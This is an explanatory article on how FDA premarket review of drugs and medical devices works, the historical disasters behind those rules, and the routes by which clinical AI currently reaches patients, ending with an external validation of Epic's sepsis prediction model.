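# Drug and Medical Device Approval as a Model for Testing Clinical AI Before Use

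## What must drugs and medical devices prove before patients get them?

In drug and medical device approval, a government examines the evidence on a medical product before its maker may sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts this examination, usually called premarket review. A company cannot sell a new drug until FDA agrees that it is safe and that it works. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, must meet a similar standard, and most other devices a lower one. Some researchers and policymakers would like to test clinical AI the same way. Clinical AI here means software built with machine learning that informs or makes decisions about the care of individual patients. How well this would work for AI depends on what approval involves, and the amount of evidence behind an "approved" product varies widely.

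### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has made a pill that it hopes will help people with heart failure live longer. Before giving it to anyone, the company tests it on cells and animals to see whether some dose might help without doing serious harm. If the pill damages the animals' livers or does nothing for their hearts, the company usually doesn't test it in people.

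Good results in animals are weak evidence about people. A systematic review from September 2026, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, covered 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents. Only 20% of the studies appeared to have led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Among 83 drugs whose outcomes the reviewers could classify, three had become new approved drugs for the condition tested.

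Before testing a drug in people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application. According to FDA's *Step 3*, the application must include animal toxicity data, manufacturing information, any earlier human data and the plan for each proposed study. FDA has 30 days to respond. It can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified, the materials for volunteers are misleading, or the application gives too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and FDA more often sends comments meant to improve the study.

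Phase 1 tests safety and dose. Between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the pill over several months. Cancer drug trials enroll patients instead. Researchers raise the dose and track how the body processes the drug and how the drug affects the body. Testing of the heart pill ends here if people cannot tolerate a dose large enough to be useful.

In phase 2, up to several hundred people with heart failure take the drug for a few months to two years. The company looks for early signs of benefit, the right dose, and side effects that healthy volunteers did not have. FDA states that studies of this size cannot show whether a drug is beneficial. They can, however, show that it probably isn't. Drugs fail at a higher rate in phase 2 than at any other stage.

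Phase 3 is the large trial that compares the drug with a placebo or the current treatment, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It tests whether patients on the drug do better, and by enough to justify the harms. If they don't, development ends, at least for this disease. Otherwise, the company applies for approval, and FDA's reviewers examine the whole file. They can refuse if the benefit is unconvincing or the risks outweigh it.

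Researchers keep studying a drug after it is approved. A side effect that occurs in one user in 10,000 has roughly a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 users. They look for such rare harms in Phase 4 studies, which enroll several thousand people after the drug is on sale. A serious enough finding can lead to a new warning or the drug's withdrawal.

### How often promising results mislead

The data company Citeline tracked 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the share that passed each stage. The last column below applies those rates to 1,000 programmes entering phase 1.

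| Stage | Share that failed here | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.7% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | 72.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 45.0% | 73 |
| FDA review | 8.2% | 67 |

The phase 3 row matters most for judging how far to trust early results. Nearly half the programmes in it failed, even though each had already passed laboratory tests, animal tests and two rounds of human study, and had looked promising enough for a company to pay for a large trial.

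Some of these failures were business decisions, and Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for dropping a drug. But Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled published data going back to 1963 and attributed about 77% of clinical failures to biological causes, mostly poor efficacy or safety. Several of these researchers belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in a high figure. However, the team classed every undisclosed reason as "non-biological", which if anything lowers the figure.

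Estimates of the overall success rate depend on what is counted. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found that 18 large companies won a first approval for an average of 14.3% of their drugs between 2006 and 2022, about twice Citeline's 6.7%. Much of the gap is probably because Citeline counts each disease a drug is tested in separately. If a drug fails in four diseases and succeeds in a fifth, Citeline counts four failures and one success, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count one success.

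The phase 1 success rate has also fallen sharply, from more than 75% of programmes in 2006–08 to fewer than 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies enrolling patients earlier and looking for signs of efficacy straight away. The fall is partly good news, since a drug that fails in phase 1 has cost less and reached fewer people than one that fails later. The overall failure rate has barely changed in sixty years, though. Filipova and colleagues put the average at 89.7% for the 1960s and 90.8% for the 2010s, and Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports no change across the industry in the latest year.

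### What counts as proof for a drug

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress wrote after disasters described in the next section, requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that these investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

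People tend to join a trial of the heart pill when they are feeling bad, and some would have improved without it. A comparison group shows how many. If doctors could choose who got the pill, they might give it to their fitter patients, which would make it look better than it is. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets it, so the groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Blinding keeps patients and staff from knowing who is taking what, so their hopes are less likely to affect the results. FDA gives the example of a test that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, where an apparent gain may be very weak evidence of benefit if the drug's side effects reveal who is taking it.

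The company must also say in advance which measure will count, because otherwise it could check many and pick one that looks favourable. By the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on any single measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is about 40%.

FDA prefers that this chosen result, the primary endpoint, reflect how patients feel, function or survive. For the heart pill, that might be deaths from any cause. A surrogate endpoint, such as the blood level of a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, stands in for such an outcome. Surrogates are quicker to measure and allow smaller trials, but they can be badly misleading. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats, and more patients died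 on two of the drugs than on placebo. FDA therefore wants evidence that links the surrogate to the real outcome. If the surrogate is only reasonably likely to predict that outcome, the drug may still qualify for accelerated approval, which comes earlier and is more conditional.

For decades FDA's default was two trials, although since 1997 Congress has allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026 the agency's then leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would be the norm. Draft guidance followed in June, but the statute has not changed. The change is smaller than it sounds because, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single main trial behind them, and FDA may still ask for two. But according to the law firm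 Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies previously had to justify leaving it out.

Suppose 1,000 drugs each enter one large trial, and 100 of them really work. Good trials detect 90 of those 100. At the 2.5% threshold, about 22 of the 900 ineffective drugs also pass by chance, so roughly one in five of the drugs that pass doesn't work. Requiring a second independent trial cuts that to less than one in a hundred. Starting with better candidates also helps, though less. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3% of those that passed a single trial would be ineffective. Similarly, FDA may demand a stricter threshold when there was little prior reason to expect a drug to work, and it wants a single trial to be either highly persuasive in itself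 or backed by strong evidence from related trials.

Besides substantial evidence that a drug is effective, FDA must find that it is safe for its intended use before approving it. Since every drug has side effects, this means judging that the benefits outweigh the risks. A trial big enough to show that the heart pill works may still be too small or too short to show whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

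### Devices: three classes and three routes

A medical device is, roughly, a product that diagnoses, treats or prevents disease without working mainly through chemical action in the body. Devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers, so a single standard would make little sense. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* describes about 1,700 generic types of device in three classes. Under section 513 of the same Act, a device's class depends on how much control is needed to give "reasonable assurance" of its safety and effectiveness, according to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*.

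Class I holds the simplest products, such as bandages. Their makers must follow general rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing quality, but most of these products need no premarket review. Class II products, such as infusion pumps and blood pressure monitors, carry moderate risk and may also have to meet special controls, such as a performance standard for that type of device. Class III products sustain life or could do grave harm if they failed. An undated guide from the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), *FDA Classification Overview for Digital Health Products*, puts 35% of devices in class I and 53% in class II, which leaves a small minority in class III.

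Most class II devices reach the market by 510(k) clearance. The maker of a new blood pressure monitor, for example, picks a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must perform at least as well as the predicate and raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions. Bench tests and accuracy measurements are often enough, and most applicants run no new clinical trial. Because FDA checks how the new device compares with the predicate, clearance does not show that the new device helps patients if nobody ever showed that the predicate did.

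Some devices have no predicate because nothing like them exists. If their risk is low or moderate, they can take the De Novo route. The maker must show, without relying on an earlier product, that general and special controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the likely benefits outweigh the likely risks. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type and writes the controls for it. Later makers can then use the device as their predicate and go through 510(k).

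Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and the normal one for class III devices. The maker of a new heart valve must supply "valid scientific evidence" that the valve itself is safe and effective, usually including a clinical trial, and FDA also examines how the company manufactures it. This is the nearest device equivalent of drug approval, but FDA's regulations say valid scientific evidence can include partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories, so a PMA need not rest on a randomised trial. Devices also don't usually go through the numbered phases, and commonly have a small feasibility study followed by one main trial.

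Europe handles drugs much as the United States does, with a public agency reviewing the evidence. For all but the lowest-risk devices, however, the maker hires a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has authorised to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and checks its technical and clinical evidence against European Union law. If it issues a certificate, the maker puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the Union.

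### Software, and the accuracy of a test

Medical devices include software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, which is called software as a medical device. A phone app that calculates a patient's insulin dose fits this definition, but the code that drives an insulin pump's motor does not, because it is part of the pump. In the United States, software as a medical device falls into the same three classes and follows the same routes as other devices.

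Much medical software, like many laboratory tests, provides information rather than treatment, so makers tend to offer accuracy as their evidence. Accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test for a cancer that ten of them have. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the test flags nine of the ten people with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so only nine of the 108 people flagged have cancer.

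Both numbers are respectable, but 92% of the alarms are false because the disease is rare in this group. In a clinic where half the patients had the cancer, about nine in ten of the same test's alarms would be right. Neither number measures whether the nine people lived longer because the test found their cancer. That depends on what their doctors did next and whether the treatment worked.

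## Which disasters produced these rules?

Lawmakers and regulators wrote most of these rules after a product had killed or injured people. Often a bill was already pending and gained enough votes to pass only after the disaster, so the new rule did not always address the failure that prompted its passage. Anyone choosing which rules to copy for clinical AI needs to know what went wrong each time and whether the new rule would have prevented it.

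### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it for safety. Federal law required only that drugs meet standards of strength and purity, and the government had to prove a label false before it could take a drug off the market.

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, had a good record as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison chemically related to antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent 633 shipments around the country. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys,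 and a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger.

The victims, many of them children with sore throats, suffered kidney failure and were ill for one to three weeks. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* counts 105 deaths. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the same total, including 71 adults, while Meadows's *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (2006) gives 107. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. They could legally seize it only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Ballentine points out that FDA could not have acted if Massengill had called it a "solution".

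A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress added a section on new drugs and passed the bill. From June 1938, a company had to send evidence to FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, although the drug was approved automatically if FDA did not respond in time.

The general lesson of Elixir Sulfanilamide is to test the product people will receive, because a change that seems trivial to its maker can make a safe product lethal. Nobody seriously disputes this in the Elixir's case, but critics do dispute how far animal tests can be trusted to find such dangers. Their main example is thalidomide.

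### Thalidomide reaches Europe, and FDA

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in 1957 as a safer sedative than barbiturates. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to the review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. By 1960, West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

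In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start. If Kelsey did not object within 60 days, approval would be automatic.

Kelsey described the review in recollections that FDA later published. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, most of which were "more testimonials than scientific studies". The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their surviving huge doses was weak evidence of safety in people. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in the company's translations. FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the review period.

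Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for long periods. Merrell had not mentioned this effect. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, but offered to put a warning on the label. Its representative argued that the drug was so widely used that someone would already have noticed any problem in pregnancy.

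For several years, babies were born with missing or shortened limbs, and hardly anyone connected the defects with thalidomide. Two clinicians independently made the connection in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of injured children at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, in addition to many deaths before birth.

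Kelsey refused to accept the drug as safe merely because there was no evidence of harm, since nobody had looked for any. She had not predicted missing limbs, and later said that her objections were largely theoretical.

### The American "trials"

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but thousands of Americans took it. The law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational use", with few conditions. Merrell, the company supplying thalidomide, gave FDA the names of about 30 or 40 investigators, but it had supplied more than 1,200 doctors. It had told some of them that the drug was about to go on sale and that they didn't need to bother much with records. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the total distributed at more than 2.5 million tablets.

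According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, Merrell wrote to only 37 of these doctors when Grünenthal withdrew the drug. Most of the others heard nothing from the company for months. The FDA did not learn how many doctors had received the drug until April 1962, after Kelsey met Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had just returned from investigating the birth defects in Germany.

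Nobody knows how many American children thalidomide injured. In August 1962 FDA estimated that nearly 20,000 patients had taken it, including 624 who were pregnant, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia gives a lower figure of at least 207 pregnant women. FDA officially counted 17 affected births, and in about half of these the mother had obtained the drug abroad. The writer Jennifer Vanderbes has since found about 100 living people who appear to be survivors.

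The official count is almost certainly too low. More than a third of the doctors FDA interviewed had not tried to contact the patients they had given thalidomide, and some no longer knew who those patients were. Kelsey acknowledged that the count left out miscarriages and probably some births. But the missing records also make the higher figure hard to confirm, because many survivors cannot prove what their mothers took.

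### Why did a safety disaster produce a rule about effectiveness?

The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which President Kennedy signed in October 1962, are best known for requiring proof that drugs work, even though thalidomide did help people sleep and the 1938 law already required proof of safety.

This was because Congress had been working on a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its high prices. Witnesses also told the senators that companies made extravagant claims based on very poor studies. Kefauver's 1961 bill covered patents and prices as well as effectiveness, and it had stalled. In July 1962 Kefauver's side leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. Congress passed a revised bill within three months. Lawmakers had by then removed most of the provisions on price competition,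 according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, but they kept the requirement to prove effectiveness.

Other parts of the amendments, and the regulations that followed in 1963, did address the thalidomide disaster. A company now had to file an Investigational New Drug application before giving a new drug to people. It also had to name its investigators and report alarming side effects at once. FDA's failure to object no longer counted as approval. Investigators also had to get patients' consent. Senator Jacob Javits added that provision after FDA's commissioner testified that doctors could decide whether to tell patients they were taking an experimental drug.

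The effectiveness rule had large consequences of its own. Congress told FDA to apply it to drugs that the agency had approved since 1938 on safety alone. FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* gives the results as of 1984:

| Result of the review | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Still pending | 167 | 5% |

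Doctors had been prescribing some of these products for decades. "Not effective" meant that a drug lacked substantial evidence for its claims, so some of the 1,051 may have worked even though no one had shown it. But a drug counted as effective if it worked for only one of the uses on its label. The review shows how hard it is to demand proof after a product is in use. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency issued one of its final decisions in May 2026, and a few cases remain open while the drugs stay on sale.

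Whether the 1962 law would have stopped thalidomide is disputed. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it would not have, because the rodents commonly used then would not have revealed the defects and a typical application covered too few newborns. It also argues that the law did great damage by delaying good drugs (discussed in a later section). *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice.

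The point about rodents is fair, although researchers soon reproduced the defects in rabbits. The point about numbers is weaker. Estimates of the risk to a baby exposed during the few sensitive weeks of early pregnancy commonly start at around 20%. At that rate, ten carefully followed pregnancies would have had an 89% chance of producing at least one affected baby. The data were missing because nobody had followed even a small group of such women. Cato's account also largely omits the rules on trials, which addressed how Americans were actually harmed.

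Wide use tests a medical product only if someone records who used it and what happened to them. A test must also include the kinds of people who will use the product.

### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 device law

The 1962 amendments did not extend premarket review to medical devices. FDA could act against a dangerous device only after it was on sale, and had to prove its case in court.

In January 1971 the A.H. Robins Company began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that a doctor places in the uterus. Robins based its promotion on a study of 640 women by Hugh Davis, a physician who had helped develop the device and had a financial interest in it. Davis reported a pregnancy rate of 1.1% a year, but the women had used the device for less than six months on average. Later studies found rates several times higher. The device's string consisted of many fine filaments inside a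 sheath, and bacteria could travel up it into the uterus. Women who became pregnant with the device in place were at particular risk of an infected miscarriage.

More than two million American women had received the Shield when Robins suspended US sales at FDA's request in June 1974. Published counts of US deaths range from about 15 to 20. Many more women suffered pelvic infections, and some became infertile. Over 300,000 people later filed claims against Robins, which went bankrupt. Many of the claims failed, so that number is not a count of injuries.

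Here too, reform was already under way. In 1970 a government committee led by the heart specialist Theodore Cooper had searched ten years of medical literature and found about 10,000 injuries linked to devices, including 731 deaths, 512 of them linked to heart valves. The committee recommended sorting devices by risk and reviewing the riskiest before sale. The Shield drew public attention to the need for this plan, and in May 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which created the three classes and the premarket routes that FDA still uses.

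The deaths came to roughly one for every 100,000 users, a rate too low for any feasible premarket trial to detect. A trial lasting a year or two, run by someone with no stake in the result, could still have shown that the Shield prevented fewer pregnancies than Davis had reported. It might also have detected the more common infections. Premarket trials and postmarket monitoring detect different harms, so a product that millions of people will use needs both.

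### Metal-on-metal hips and chains of predicates

Thousands of devices were already on sale in 1976, and Congress let them stay. Through what became 510(k) clearance, it also let makers of newer devices use the older ones as predicates, partly to keep the old products from gaining a monopoly.

A maker can choose as its predicate a device that was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier one. If device B resembles device A, C resembles B, and D resembles C, D may still differ a great deal from A.

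FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip from the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, in 2005 without a clinical trial. Its ball and cup were both metal, and as they rubbed together they could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's chain of predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The earliest included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned.

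DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. The joint registry for England and Wales, which records hip replacements and repeat operations, showed that surgeons had replaced about 13% of ASR XL hips within five years. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% in ten years. A related DePuy product, which capped the patient's own thigh bone and used the same kind of cup, needed premarket approval in the United States, and FDA refused approval in 2009 based on the evidence submitted. Patients received the ASR XL because it qualified for an easier route to market. FDA did not require premarket approval for all metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

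The lesson for other products is that similarity to a product already on sale supports a new one only as well as the evidence behind the original does. People disagree about how much this counts against 510(k). In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the route could not reliably establish safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. FDA and the device industry disagreed. The same year, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen reported that 80 of the 113 devices in FDA's most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had come through 510(k). But 510(k) also handles most of the devices that FDA reviews, and the great majority never face such a recall. Recalls are also a poor measure because a device that does nothing for patients may never be recalled.

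The ASR hips had also been on sale in Europe since 2003, after review by a notified body. Registries in Australia and Britain exposed the problem, which is a strong argument for tracking every patient who receives an implant.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three of them died from their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

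The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons. It could also treat them with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The strong beam must never fire without the target in place. Earlier AECL machines had physical safety locks to prevent this, but the company relied on software for the Therac-25.

In March 1986, an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed changes made during that time, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Because the machine often stopped for minor faults, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient died five months later. A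 second patient at the clinic died after the same error occurred in April.

AECL had reused parts of the software from its earlier machines and took their safety record as reassurance. The Therac-20 contained the same error, but its physical locks had kept the error from hurting anyone. AECL's formal safety analysis had largely left out software errors. After the first accidents, the company told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, and hospitals did not always learn of accidents elsewhere.

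After the Therac-25 accidents, FDA had the machine's maker, AECL, add physical locks and correct the software. It also began to look more closely at how manufacturers develop and test device software. No single law followed from the accidents, but since 1990 US law has required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

Medical software should be tested as part of the whole system, with real users working at their normal speed. Leveson and Turner warned against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a few bugs that better testing would have caught. A second software error, behind the overdose of January 1987, appeared only when an operator pressed a button at the instant a counter rolled over to zero. Testers could easily miss a fault like that, so a safe design has to limit the harm when the software is wrong.

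### TGN1412

In 2006 the German company TeGenero had regulators' permission to begin human tests of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated the immune system's T cells. The company hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose planned for the first human trial.

On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, staff gave the drug to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. They started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all the men had received their doses before the first fell ill. Within 90 minutes all six men given the drug were ill with a violent immune reaction, and within a day they were in intensive care with failing organs. All survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

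British regulators found no fault in the trial that would explain the reaction, and attributed it to an unexpected biological effect of the drug. Researchers later showed that the relevant T cells in the monkeys lacked the molecule TGN1412 acts on, so the reassuring animal results had come from a species that could not have the reaction.

The government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which recommended giving a high-risk new drug to one person first and waiting long enough to see any reaction before dosing the next. It also advised basing the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans, whereas companies had usually worked down from the dose that animals tolerated. Both ideas entered European guidelines in 2007. When another company later resumed human tests of the antibody, it started at one-thousandth of the London dose.

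The same caution applies to any product whose first use could go badly wrong. Testers should expose a few people, wait, and decide in advance what would stop the test. But waiting only helps if the harm appears during the wait. In a trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016, volunteers took an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474 every day, and the first to fall seriously ill did so on the fifth day. Staff gave the others in his group another dose the next morning, before learning how ill he was. He died, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms. European regulators then revised their guidelines to cover repeated doses as well as the first one.

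## How does clinical AI reach patients today, and on what evidence?

Most of the clinical AI that FDA reviews goes through 510(k) clearance, the route that allowed the ASR XL hip implant to be sold without a clinical trial. Much other clinical AI reaches patients without FDA review. A product's path depends mainly on what its maker says it is for, who will use it and whether it reads medical images, and less on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

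### Inside FDA review

FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised since 1995. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the version of 4 September 2026, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a similar total. The true number is probably higher, because FDA compiles the list from public information and does not claim it is complete.

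By IntuitionLabs' count, 1,553 of these devices came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The 510(k) share was almost the same at the end of 2025, when 1,376 of the 1,430 authorised devices had that clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. FDA authorised 331 devices in 2025, compared with about two a year between 1995 and 2014. Roughly three quarters of the total are radiology products. Such a product might mark a suspicious spot on a lung scan, or move a scan with a possible brain haemorrhage to the top of the radiologist's queue.

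For a 510(k) application, the maker of such a product can usually measure its accuracy on stored scans whose diagnosis is already known.

In October 2025 a petition asked FDA to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review, including programs that detect disease and programs that sort urgent scans. The petition came from the AI company Harrison.ai, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of postmarket monitoring. FDA also argued in the letter that having one cleared product does not show that a company can develop the next one well. The matter may not be closed, since FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the device centre's announcements,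 lists another Federal Register notice on exempting these types of device on 16 September.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, had hardly entered this system by mid-2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found in June that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In March FDA had given a patient-facing product from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers but does not allow sale. In August FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which asks for comments but sets no rules. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach, with refinements.

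### Outside FDA review

FDA has authority over software only if it is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including programs for hospital administration, electronic patient records and apps that encourage healthy living. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care.

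Decision-support software must meet four conditions to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, so a tool for patients does not qualify. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. A program that reads a patient's chart, suggests three antibiotics and shows the guideline passage supporting each one could meet all four conditions, but it would be regulated as a device if it also analysed the patient's chest X-ray.

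FDA's interpretation of these conditions has loosened. Under its 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. In January 2026 FDA issued new guidance under which it chooses not to enforce the requirements that apply to some of this software, a policy called enforcement discretion. A program may now offer a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. FDA still considers software for urgent decisions a device, because the clinician would have no time to check its reasoning. The Congressional Research Service describes FDA's recent approach in this area as "somewhat deregulatory".

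The fourth condition suits software that applies written rules better than it suits machine learning. A doctor can compare a rule-based recommendation with the guideline it came from, but can't realistically check how a model weighed 200 entries in a patient's record, even if the entries themselves are visible. Exemption frees the software's maker from reporting injuries to FDA as well as from premarket review, because the reporting duty applies only to devices.

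Hospitals also build their own models. FDA's regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear whether a hospital group with dozens of sites counts as a practitioner, and in practice hospitals decide for themselves how to test what they build. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey to measure how often hospitals test their predictive models. About 65% of hospitals used such models, whether bought or built. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. These figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do, because they rely on hospitals' own reports and the survey did not cover how thorough the checks were.

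General chatbots fall outside FDA review for another reason. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which FDA judges largely from the maker's claims. A chatbot sold for general purposes, with a warning not to rely on it for diagnosis, is not ordinarily a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, which is far more people than most authorised devices reach.

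### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many American hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. The model recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review and before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of it.

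*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared scores the model had already produced with whether patients developed sepsis. The scores covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

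At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts would have been correct. Most of the correct alerts would also have given doctors little new information, because only 183 of the sepsis patients the model flagged, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics.

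Epic objected that hospitals tune the model before using it and that the Michigan team had not. Tuning the threshold can reduce missed cases but cause more false alarms, or the reverse. It cannot make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, which the team measured separately. Given a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis and another without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%. However, the study covered one hospital and did not test whether alerts changed what doctors did or how patients fared.

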